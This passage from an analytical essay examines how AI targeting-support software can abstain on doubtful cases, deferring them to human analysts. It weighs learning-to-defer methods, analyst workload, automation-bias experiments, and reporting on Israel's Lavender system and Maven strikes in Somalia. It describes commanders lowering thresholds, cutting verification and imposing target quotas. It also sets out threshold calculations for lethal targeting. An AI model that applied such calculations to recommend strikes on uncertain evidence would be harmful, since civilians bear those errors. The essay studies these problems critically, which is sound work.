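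It would not be hard to measure whether tuning that reduces refusals also reduces abstention. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) tests abstention and safety refusals separately. A military could run both kinds of test before and after tuning, using matched pairs of lawful targeting questions in which one version contains enough evidence and the other does not. If tuning cut refusals on the complete versions from 40% to 2%, but also cut abstention on the incomplete ones from 90% to 50%, the model would be more willing to help but five times as likely to answer when it should not.

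## What happens when uncertain cases are handed to people

When a model withholds a recommendation because the evidence is insufficient, a person has to decide what happens next. Passing the case to an analyst helps only if the analyst has time to examine it and is more likely than the model to identify the object correctly.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty for abstaining, regardless of who receives the case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced that penalty with the errors of the person who decides next, and called the method learning to defer. In their example, a model that detects skin cancer is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. It should normally pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer even though it is uncertain.

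Training minimises the combined loss of the model and the person:

Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × person's loss]

Here s is 1 when the case goes to the person and 0 when the model answers. If the person's loss is the same on every case, the method reduces to ordinary abstention with a fixed penalty.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when all mistakes count equally. For a case x, the system should:

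defer if P(person is right | x) − c ≥ P(model is right | x)

The optional term c is the penalty for asking the duty analyst. If the model's confidence in its identification of the truck at dusk is 72%, and the analyst is right about 75% of such trucks, the system should defer if c is 0 but not if c is 0.05.

Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" as an extra label to an ordinary classifier. They train it on examples that include both the true label and a person's answer, so training can focus on the cases the person gets wrong.

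Those training examples are hard for a military to collect, because it seldom learns what was actually in a truck. If the analysts' own judgements were used as the true labels, the analysts would appear to make no mistakes, and the model would learn to defer every case to them. Analysts also change jobs, so a model trained on their decisions may not suit their replacements. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, but a model trained on the average analyst may send the wrong cases to an analyst who differs from that average.

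### Choosing between reviewers

Later versions choose among several experts. Mao gives each expert, which can be a person or a larger model, its own accuracy and cost. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses a changing group of experts, as there would be in an operations centre that works in shifts.

The choice also depends on how bad each mistake is. Singh and colleagues add the reviewer's errors to the cost of a review. If p is the probability that the truck is a lawful target, d the cost of the review and ε the reviewer's error rate, deferring has an expected cost of:

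d + ε × [(1 − p) × F + p × M]

F and M are again the penalties for a false recommendation (here 100) and a missed target (here 10). The table applies the formula to the truck, with p = 0.72 and invented figures for the reviewers.

| Option | Cost of review | Error rate | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend the truck now | – | – | 28.0 |
| Hold fire and close the case | – | – | 7.2 |
| Ask an analyst who has the same footage | 2 | 25% | 10.8 |
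| Send a second drone with a thermal camera | 4 | 3% | 5.1 |

The drone is the best option, although it costs twice as much as the analyst. If no drone is available, holding fire is better than asking the analyst. A system trained only for accuracy could choose the analyst because the analyst is right slightly more often than the model.

Troublingly, the formula lowers the threshold for recommending a target when reviewers are less reliable. With d at 2 and perfect reviewers, the software should recommend a target only when it is at least 98% sure. If the reviewers are wrong 30% of the time, deferral becomes less attractive and the threshold falls to about 93%. But a shortage of good analysts doesn't make it more likely that a truck carries rockets, so a military should keep the threshold at 98% and hold fire on the cases that nobody can check properly.

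### When there are too few analyst hours

Suppose a system processes 1,000 cases a day and defers 200 of them. At ten minutes each, the reviews take about 33 hours. Four analysts who can each spend six hours a day on reviews have only 24 hours, enough for 144 cases.

If the other 56 cases wait each day, the backlog reaches nearly 400 within a week. That delay may be tolerable when the possible target is an ammunition depot, but a truck will have left before anyone reviews the case. The analysts could instead shorten each review to about seven minutes, which leaves less time to find older footage or consult a colleague. On a day with 600 deferrals, they would have less than two and a half minutes per case.

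Commanders could also lower the threshold so that the model defers only 144 cases, but it would then answer another 56 that it had previously deferred as too uncertain. A safer choice is to let unreviewed cases lapse without a recommendation. This will miss some real targets, but it keeps the legal default of holding fire when doubt remains.

Delays can occur even when a team has enough hours on average, because cases arrive in bursts. If an analyst can review six cases an hour and receives an average of five, with random variation in arrivals and review times, the average wait is 50 minutes under a standard queueing formula. At three cases an hour, it falls to ten minutes. A team that handles dynamic strikes therefore needs spare capacity, even though it will look like idle time on a staffing chart.

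Deferred cases also tend to take longer than ordinary ones. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, allowed five to ten seconds for a difficult wildlife photograph and one second for an easy one. Deferring 1% of the photographs would still cut the maximum review time from 302 hours a month to about three. But their model was already right about 97% of the time, and a targeting model working on harder images would have to defer far more.

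In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) choose the thresholds for human review to fit a fixed number of reviews. When all mistakes count equally, they send people the cases with predicted probabilities closest to 50%. Further reviews bring diminishing returns in their simulations, though they assume that reviewers never make mistakes.

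The order of review changes when a false recommendation is ten times as bad as a missed target. A perfect review then prevents the most expected harm when the probability of a real target is about 91%, where recommending and dismissing would be equally harmful on average. It prevents 9.1 units of expected harm there, compared with 5 at 50%. Analysts with limited time should therefore start with the cases nearest 91%, even though the model is much less sure about those near 50%.

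### Hiding the model's guess or showing it

All these calculations assume that people judge a deferred case as they would without the model. Bondi and colleagues tested this with 198 online participants, who each checked 80 photographs from the Serengeti for animals. The model had deferred on every photograph, but the message beside each one varied.

| Message | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
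| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model deferred, with its guess | About 59% |
| The model's guess only | About 56.5% |

The last two figures follow from averages in the paper. Participants did best when they knew that the model had deferred but did not see its guess. Bondi and colleagues think participants may have inferred that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but the experiment did not measure how long participants looked.

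Seeing only the model's guess lowered participants' accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on photographs the model had misjudged and raised it by 5.1 points on the rest. Participants followed the guess more often when they were unsure of their own answer. The experiment used equal numbers of right and wrong guesses, but the model was right on about 58% of all the photographs it deferred. At that rate the gains and losses would almost cancel out, so the case for hiding the guess is weaker than the table suggests.

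Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied 259 clinicians treating patients with acute breathing problems. Each clinician read nine cases and decided whether to treat the patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which could occur in any combination. For the last six cases, one group saw all of a model's predictions. For the other group, a notice that the model was deferring replaced each wrong prediction and a few right ones. The table covers the conditions for which the model would withhold its prediction.

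| Setting | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to their usual level, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than when they worked without a model. They may have taken a missing pneumonia prediction to mean that the patient did not have pneumonia, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not mean this. Or the predictions on the screen may have drawn their attention away from the missing ones.

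Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

An analyst who takes the lack of a target recommendation to mean "not a target" will hold fire, which is the safe error for civilians. But if software that looks for civilians near a target shows nothing when it is uncertain, an analyst could assume that no civilians are there and approve a strike that kills them. Such software should therefore mark uncertain areas as "unknown" on the map.

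Sargeant and colleagues would keep the uncertain prediction on the screen and add a yellow flag, after training users in what the flag means. They acknowledge that people struggle to interpret uncertainty information. In the Serengeti experiment, the closest equivalent was a message that gave both the deferral and the model's guess, and it led to worse results than the deferral alone. It seems safer to hide the model's guess about a possible target until the analyst has recorded a first judgement.

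### Showing a set of possible answers

Software can show every label it has not ruled out, instead of one guess or none. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports evidence that people can use such sets effectively. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports a large experiment with images in which people were more accurate with smaller sets, unless the images were very easy. People also did better when they had to choose from the set than when they could pick a label outside it.

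Forcing an analyst to choose from a set of labels would be dangerous in targeting. If the software showed only "rocket carrier" and "ammunition truck", an analyst who could see pipes under the tarpaulin could not give the correct answer. Any set should therefore include "civilian" and "cannot tell", and the analyst should be free to reject every option.

Prediction sets are most useful when there are many possible labels. Narrowing 20 vehicle types to three shows an analyst which features to compare, but a set containing both "target" and "civilian" gives them little more information than an abstention would. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) cautions that researchers do not yet understand well how people use these sets.

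### Automation bias in identifying aircraft

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on it in a security setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each participant classified ten partly hidden aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each.

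In most rounds, participants then received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The adviser was described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed about 23% of their answers. After advice from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with somewhat more, and 16% among those with the most. Someone who has had a short introduction to AI may therefore be more likely to follow its advice than someone who has had none. Participants also changed their answers more often on harder images and when they had done badly during practice.

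These rates are an imperfect measure of automation bias, because changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, separated right advice from wrong. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds they analysed, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, against 9.0% for the comparison group. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

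Rejecting good advice was a larger problem in both groups, occurring in about 45% of trials. Cadets switched almost twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, but the description made almost no difference to the comparison group. This suggests that officers can learn to take a system's reliability into account, though it does not show that they would notice a warning about a single image.

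The cadets' answers are encouraging evidence for training, but they came from a short survey with no lives at stake. What the training teaches also matters, since the Army had trained its Patriot crews in Iraq to trust their software. The surveys took place three years apart, so greater familiarity with AI in 2025 may explain part of the difference.

### Whether people trust the remaining recommendations too much

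The cadet experiment could not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software gave no alert. At Minab, some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence, so the lack of a warning may have reassured them.

When a model withholds a recommendation, people could become more careful with that case and less careful with the recommendations it does make. The Serengeti results offer some support for the first effect. The clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred, though they did not become more accurate. None of these experiments measured whether people checked the remaining recommendations less.

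A model that withholds its weakest target recommendations may make people complacent about the rest, though the evidence is indirect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Withholding the weakest recommendations makes the remaining ones more accurate, so it could have the same effect.

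Abstaining could lose its benefit if it leads reviewers to check the remaining recommendations less carefully. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 70% of the mistakes, so 15 get through. If the model withholds 200 recommendations, including 30 of the wrong ones, only 20 mistakes remain. But if reviewers then catch only 20% of those, 16 get through. A military that adds abstention should therefore keep checking the recommendations that the software still issues, and track how many mistakes its reviewers catch.

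### Alarm fatigue

People who receive too many warnings that turn out not to matter may stop responding to them, a problem called alarm fatigue. Deferral can cause it even when the model is right to be uncertain. For example, an analyst reviewing the last 1,000 abstentions in Geifman and El-Yaniv's photograph test would find a mistake in only about one case out of 18, and might reasonably start approving the rest at a glance.

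A review that confirms the model's guess still has some value, because nobody knew beforehand that the guess was right. But people have limited attention, and commanders had already ignored the blanket alerts before Minab.

Software can reduce the number of warnings without lowering the threshold for recommending a target. For example, it can combine 30 uncertain frames of one truck into a single case and close the case when the truck leaves the area. The number of flagged recommendations also needs a limit, because if 400 of 1,000 carry the same yellow mark, a commander can't tell which ones need attention first.

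### When the reviewer knows no more than the model

Madras and colleagues assume that the person has information the model lacks. An imagery analyst may know that builders use the road by the depot, or have access to an intercepted call. But if the analyst has only the same blurred frame as the model, deferral may just add another guess.

People and models often find the same images difficult. When Serengeti participants did not see the model's prediction, they were right on about 66% of the photographs it had classified correctly, but only about 50% of those it had misclassified, which is no better than chance because half the photographs contained an animal.

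Sargeant and colleagues raise a similar problem with predictions of whether a borrower will default, because a loan officer can't foresee a default any better than the model can. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, warn that some military uncertainty, such as where an enemy will move next, is irreducible. The load under a tarpaulin is different, because another sensor or a short wait may reveal it.

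The usual learning-to-defer rule is a poor fit for targeting because it lets the model answer whenever the analyst is no better than the model. The model may then recommend a truck as a target when neither of them can identify it. A targeting system needs a third option: to withhold a recommendation without asking anyone to guess.

Before the software defers a case to an analyst, it should check that the analyst has another source of evidence or relevant expertise. The analyst should record what new information settled the question, because a signature alone would make a guess look like verification. If there is no new information, "cannot tell" should be an acceptable answer, and it should keep the object off the target list.

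## How pressure for speed and output reduces abstention

An analyst who answers "cannot tell" keeps a doubtful object off the target list but leaves headquarters with one fewer target. Commanders who want more targets can get them without changing the model. They can lower the threshold, shorten the review, widen the definition of a target, judge staff by how many targets they produce, or refuse to wait for another look. Soldiers and officials have described all of these practices in Israel's war in Gaza, which began after Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023.

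### Lavender and its movable threshold

Much of the public evidence about Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants, comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which draws on interviews with six intelligence officers who used AI to find targets during the war. They said Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

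Engineers gave Lavender data on known members, and it rated other people by how closely they resembled those members. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit that developed Lavender, lists features that could raise a person's rating in a system of this kind, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phone or address. These features are weak evidence in wartime. One officer pointed out that during a war Palestinians change phones all the time, lose them, or give them to friends and relatives.

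Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, was trained on people labelled as militants and people whose status nobody had confirmed. A model trained this way has no confirmed civilians in its data, so a rating of 90 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance that the person is a militant.

Someone must set a threshold before the ratings mark anyone as a target. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre said his staff ranked the results of a similar tool and chose the threshold themselves. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that during the war, superiors shouted at staff to bring more targets. On days when too few people had a high enough rating, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lowering the threshold could therefore make a man a target even though nobody had learned anything new about him.

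At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. B. stressed that the number kept changing with the threshold and the definition of a Hamas operative.

About two weeks into the war, staff reportedly checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and found that it had correctly identified 90% of them as affiliated with Hamas. The officers said the military then approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists. If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 people, Lavender would have marked about 3,700 of them wrongly.

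A random sample of 400 people is a reasonable test, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. But the result holds only for the threshold in use at the time. Suppose a threshold marks 10,000 people, 90% of them militants, and lowering it adds 5,000 more, of whom only 60% are militants. Overall accuracy falls to 80%, and the number of people wrongly marked triples from 1,000 to 3,000.

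The 90% figure is also doubtful at the peak. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), a report on the same six officers, cites prewar American and Israeli estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 people in Hamas's military wing. Ninety per cent of 37,000 is 33,300. The list also covered Islamic Jihad, and the estimates may have been too low, but Lavender would have had to find nearly every fighter in Gaza for both figures to be correct.

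B. told +972 that he spent about 20 seconds checking each person, did dozens of these checks a day, and verified only that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. He said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. Checking the target's sex would miss these mistakes. Three dozen checks at 20 seconds each take 12 minutes, so lack of time may not fully explain why the checks were so brief. B. said officers checked more carefully at first but stopped doing so once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time, which resembles the automation bias in the aircraft experiments.

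### The Israeli military's denial and the limits of the sourcing

The Israeli military denies much of this account. It told +972 that it does not use AI to incriminate people and that an analyst must independently verify each target. It told The Guardian that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It added that it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one.

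That last statement is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which an Israeli officer described such a tool. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) also observes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second review, though the lack of a denial does not confirm it.

Later reporting supports parts of the story. Three people described Lavender's scores to The Washington Post for a December 2024 investigation. The New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Three officers said that some units treated anyone listed in Lavender as a confirmed militant. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

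At least eight officers told the Times that the amount of checking varied from unit to unit. Some officers confirmed a person as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. B.'s figure of 20 seconds may therefore describe his own work accurately without being typical of the military as a whole.

Nearly all these sources are anonymous, and the same people may have spoken to more than one outlet. In a published reply to Elliott, a former military lawyer objected to treating the sources' claims as established. The officers who spoke to +972 disagree about dates. The approval to rely on Lavender reportedly came about two weeks into the war, yet one officer said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Human Rights Watch reported that it was not possible to document when and where the military used its digital tools, or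 how far it combined them with other intelligence.

The evidence is strong that Lavender had a rating and a threshold that officers could change. Nobody outside the military knows how often officers lowered the threshold or how many people died as a result.

### Fewer checks and a wider definition of a target

A commander can also leave the threshold unchanged and remove the checks that follow it. Two people told the Post that Israeli rules had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources or analysts to validate a Lavender prediction, and that the military cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without corroborating the predictions at all.

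Requiring less human intelligence to confirm a target can let many more mistakes through. Suppose a single piece of intelligence would wrongly appear to confirm three in ten of the civilians a model had marked. If the pieces are independent, requiring two lets 9% of those mistakes through, requiring one lets 30% through, and requiring none lets them all through. One person familiar with the work told the Post that halving the requirement was acceptable in a war, and that the trouble began when soldiers sometimes skipped it altogether.

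Widening the definition of a target is harder to detect than either of these. +972's sources said that in earlier wars the military used the term "human target" only for senior commanders, whom it could bomb at home after a long individual investigation. After 7 October it applied the term to every member of Hamas's military wing. One source, B., said that officers at times defined a Hamas operative more broadly still, and that Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data also included civil defence workers.

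A confidence threshold doesn't protect civilians when the definition of a target is broadened, because the model may be right that a man works for the police. An accuracy test doesn't detect the change either. Marking a policeman counts as an error under the narrow definition but a success under the broad one, so measured accuracy can stay at 90% while the software marks more civilians. Kingsley reports that the military's targets also came to include lookouts and money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds. A lookout may be taking a direct part in the fighting, but the case for targeting a money changer is much weaker.

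### Counting the targets that staff produce

Before the war, Israeli intelligence kept a "target bank" of researched and vetted people and places. The air force used up much of it within days, according to 11 officers and officials interviewed by the Times, and intelligence staff came under intense pressure to refill it. Five officers said many of them were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day.

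When analysts have a daily quota of targets, each abstention makes the quota harder to meet. If an analyst has to propose ten people and the evidence supports only six, they must add four they would otherwise have left out. SelectiveNet's coverage target has the same flaw because it penalizes the model during training for answering less than a set share of cases.

Officers may treat even a limit as a quota. On 8 October 2023, the military's high command allowed strikes that would together endanger up to 500 civilians a day. Officials told the Times this was a precaution to cap the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, co-author of the sliding scale for doubtful targets, warned that mid-ranking officers could read it as a number they had to reach. The high command removed the limit two days later.

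Staff can add targets without orders when the number of attacks falls. One of +972's sources said that he once responded to such a drop by adding, on his own initiative, about 1,200 people to a system that tracked targets to their homes. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone at his level to make.

The preference for countable results predates the war. The sociologist Yagil Levy, cited in a London Review of Books essay on Israeli kill lists, writes that by the late 2010s killing had become the Israeli military's main measure of effectiveness. It judged operations by the number of targets generated and the percentage of assassinations carried out, neither of which counts correct decisions to leave someone off the list. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, boasted in 2023 that analysts used to find 50 targets in Gaza a year and that software now produced 100 a day.

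### Treating another look as delay

Deferral works only if someone is willing to wait for the answer. The Unit 8200 commander's book describes people as a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. That is fair if every target is sound, but when some are not, the people who slow the process might also notice the mistakes.

In November and December 2023, Israeli Air Force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance to look for civilians before strikes, according to internal assessments seen by the Times. They were asking for a form of deferral, but the military took little or no action for at least several weeks. American special operations officers also warned that Israel's method of estimating civilian numbers from phone signals was badly inaccurate.

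In mid-November, the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had left, and the strike killed two women. Checking his location again might have spared them, even if the original identification was correct. American commanders made a similar choice before Minab when they bypassed warnings about old records.

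People also find it harder to question a recommendation when they can't see where it came from. Former officials told The Washington Post that reports to senior Israeli commanders did not say whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. A commander who might have wanted a second opinion on Lavender's output could not tell which findings came from it. Two former leaders added that Unit 8200 had once let junior analysts take concerns straight to top commanders, and that the emphasis on technology weakened this practice.

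### Somalia before and after Maven

The Gaza accounts describe how pressure works but give no figures for harm before and after a change. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) attempts such a comparison for Somalia, where American forces began using Maven's computer vision in December 2017. The analysis, a joint project of The Intercept and Airwars, covers the two years on either side of that date. The figures below come from a summary of the article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from those figures.

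| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. If strikes had remained as deadly as before, 153 of them would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. The change in the last row could easily have arisen by chance, because it compares roughly 9 strikes out of 64 with a little over 30 out of 153.

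The comparison cannot isolate the effect of AI, because the rules for strikes changed in the same year. In March 2017 Donald Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which meant that strikes no longer required near certainty that they would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who led American special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for who could be a target "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more widely.

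The looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the comparison's "before" period mixes strikes made under both sets of rules. A fairer test would compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules and in similar places. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi concedes that this makes it almost impossible to establish AI's role from a large enough sample.

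Shabibi is right on the narrower point that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate in Somalia. One would expect more strikes from a tool designed to find targets faster, but also from looser rules. The two may have reinforced each other, since faster detection has more effect when officers need less certainty to act on it.

### Who is blamed for which mistake

An officer who withholds a target can be blamed if the target later kills someone. Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, said in September 2024 that he would step down, amid growing questions about the failure to foresee the Hamas attack. The attack on the frigate Stark had earlier prompted American rules that stressed the right to fire first.

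A wrongful strike is easier to overlook. Eleven officers involved in choosing targets told the Times that the Israeli military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* counts 91 to 167 civilian deaths, from 37 incidents, that American forces have confirmed or at least two credible sources have reported. American forces have confirmed five deaths. Experts interviewed for The Intercept (2019) suggested that looser targeting standards may lead the military to count some dead civilians as combatants.

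Confirmation has since become less likely. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026), an article for the anti-war news site Antiwar.com, reports that US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. The command's own count of strikes for 2026 had passed 100 by the end of November.

Chow's rule can show how this imbalance might affect a threshold. With penalties of 100 for a false recommendation, 10 for a missed target and 2 for looking again, the software should recommend a target at 98% confidence or more. If the officer who sets the threshold answers for every missed target but for only one wrongful strike in 20, a false recommendation carries an average penalty of 5 for the officer, and a threshold of 60% minimises the officer's expected penalty. At that threshold, the software would recommend the truck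 at dusk, which it identified with 72% confidence.

This calculation is an inference about incentives, and no study has shown that officers set thresholds this way. Many officers take the risk to civilians seriously whether or not anyone will find out. The military punishes some mistakes, as it did after Uruzgan, but that strike left many surviving witnesses, while a strike on a man alone on a rural road may leave none. Maven's integration lead, Colin Carroll, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than America's more prominent wars, which suggests that people notice where mistakes have fewer consequences for them.

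### Careers and vendors

There is little direct evidence about career incentives. An intelligence veteran told the London Review of Books that people were rewarded for leading projects with "artificial intelligence" in the title, and commanders gave medals to conscripts who helped automate intelligence work. Another veteran, a reservist whom the essay calls David, said his surveillance unit became a targeting unit as soon as the war began. Its commander felt he had "to show some kind of success" to keep the support of military leaders, and standards fell as a result.

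David connects a commander's standing with weaker standards, but he is one man describing one unit. None of the veterans describes an officer losing a promotion for withholding targets. Given what the military measured and rewarded, promotion boards plausibly favour high output, but testing this would require personnel records. An American inquiry into alleged civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018 had already reported that staff felt pressure to produce results quickly, so the problem is not unique to Israel.

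Companies that sell targeting software also have an incentive to emphasize speed, whatever their intentions, because speed is easier to prove and sell than protection against wrongful strikes. A vendor can demonstrate in an afternoon that its product builds a target list in minutes. To show that the product prevents wrongful strikes, the vendor would need to know what each object really was, and militaries seldom find out.

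When Airwars and The Intercept asked Palantir about Maven, a spokesperson called the company's technology critical to deterrence and "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The reply, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, includes no error rate. The Pentagon decided in 2026 to make Maven a programme of record, which secures its place across the military. If the Pentagon's performance measures for that programme cover only speed and the number of users, Palantir will have little commercial reason to improve how the software withholds doubtful targets.

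Vendors don't fully explain the pressure for output, because it also grew at Unit 8200, which considered hiring outside firms such as Palantir for its data analysis but decided to build its own software. By October 2023, 60% of the unit's staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier, and it had cut Arabic specialists, who would have been a natural choice to review deferred cases. One audit found that some of the unit's language software misunderstood important Arabic slang.

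### Whether faster analysis leaves more time for checking

Delay sometimes leads to deaths. A launcher that gets away may fire on a town an hour later. On 7 October, the Israeli military feared an invasion from Lebanon as well as further attacks from Gaza. An officer who defended the use of Lavender told +972 that there is no time in a war to investigate every target, so one has to accept some mistakes.

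That argument is strongest for targets about to attack and much weaker for a junior militant asleep at home. Sources told +972 that the military usually attacked such men at home because they were easier to find there. Elliott adds that Israel had no ground troops in Gaza on 8 October, so the main threat to its forces from there was rockets. Waiting a day to confirm a low-ranking man's identity would usually have done Israel little military harm, and Chow's rule sets a high threshold when waiting does little harm.

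Defenders of the technology also argue more broadly that it can reduce casualties and improve targeting. The Israeli military told the Post that its tools had reduced harm to civilians and made a human-led process more accurate. Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, argued that finding enemy forces faster shortens a war and so reduces casualties. The former military lawyer who replied to Elliott thinks an army can use such technology to improve its targeting and its compliance with the law.

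A former Israeli officer said that image recognition cut a week of searching satellite photographs to 30 minutes. A team with 400 working hours could prepare ten targets if each needed 40 hours of research. If software cuts the research to half an hour per target, the same ten targets take five hours, and the team has almost 40 hours left to check each one. But if headquarters asks for 800 targets, the research alone takes all 400 hours, and the team has no time to check any of them.

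In Gaza, the available evidence suggests that the military used much of the saved time to process more targets. It announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its air campaign, or 36 an hour. Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at a time, which would have given each about 17 minutes per target if they reviewed every one. The lawyer who replied says that not every file needs a legal review, and some of the sites had been on the list since before the war. But he also recalls that his reviews in earlier operations several times stopped a strike that would have killed civilians, which is a good reason to protect the time for them.

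The Post reports that vetting a recommendation took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Kingsley reports that several elite units had more time to find small numbers of senior leaders. Officers tracking low-ranking militants often lacked the time or resources for close surveillance. So the same military could use its software carefully to find a few targets but become careless when it wanted thousands.

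In Iran, staff reportedly used the time that Maven saved to hit more targets on the first day, while many old records went unchecked. The check that Palantir added after Minab shows that software can also do some of the verification.

Misztal's claim that speed shortens wars is harder to test, because nobody can say how long the war in Gaza would have lasted without the software. When he made the claim, the war was in its fifteenth month, and Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate civilians from combatants, had counted 45,000 dead.

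B. offered a different defence, saying he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger can distort a soldier's judgement, and a model's ratings don't depend on anyone's mood. But people working in that same atmosphere chose the threshold, the definition of an operative and the length of the review. To benefit from a steady rating, a military would have to settle those choices before a war starts and make them difficult to change during it.

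Such restraint is possible even during a war. From November 2023, Israel tightened some of its rules and halved the number of civilians officers could endanger in strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat. Sources told +972 Magazine that by the following spring the military had stopped selecting large numbers of junior militants to bomb in their homes, partly because of American pressure. They also said most homes in Gaza were already damaged or destroyed, and one officer said the main reason for stopping was to save bombs.

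## How far machine abstention can match the legal duty, and how to test it

If a military wants its software to keep withholding doubtful targets under pressure, it has to decide which parts of a commander's duty the software can carry out. Software can help with each part of declining to attack, but people have to complete it.

| Part of the practice | Software can | Software can only prompt people to | Software cannot |
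|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Issue no recommendation when evidence is weak or missing | Treat the object as protected | Stop a commander from attacking anyway |
| Burden of proof | Withhold until evidence supports each required condition | Supply the missing evidence | Decide how much proof is enough |
| Looking again | Compare newer images and request another sensor | Wait for the result | Judge whether the wait is worth the military risk |
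| Stopping | Withdraw a recommendation when new data contradicts it | Call off an attack already under way | Notice changes that its sensors miss |
| Responsibility | Record who set a threshold or overrode it | Give their reasons | Answer for a strike |

Machine abstention matches the legal duty most closely in its default, which is to hold back when in doubt. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that a weapon gives effect to the rule of doubt when it withholds an attack because its confidence is too low. The question for the programming is then whether a reasonable commander would accept the chosen confidence level. Damian Copeland, whom Sari cites, thinks words such as "doubt" refer to human thought, so a state may require a person to apply the rule. That dispute matters less for decision-support software, because a person still decides on the attack.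 But the software's abstention doesn't protect an unknown aircraft if the crew treats it as hostile, as happened on the Vincennes.

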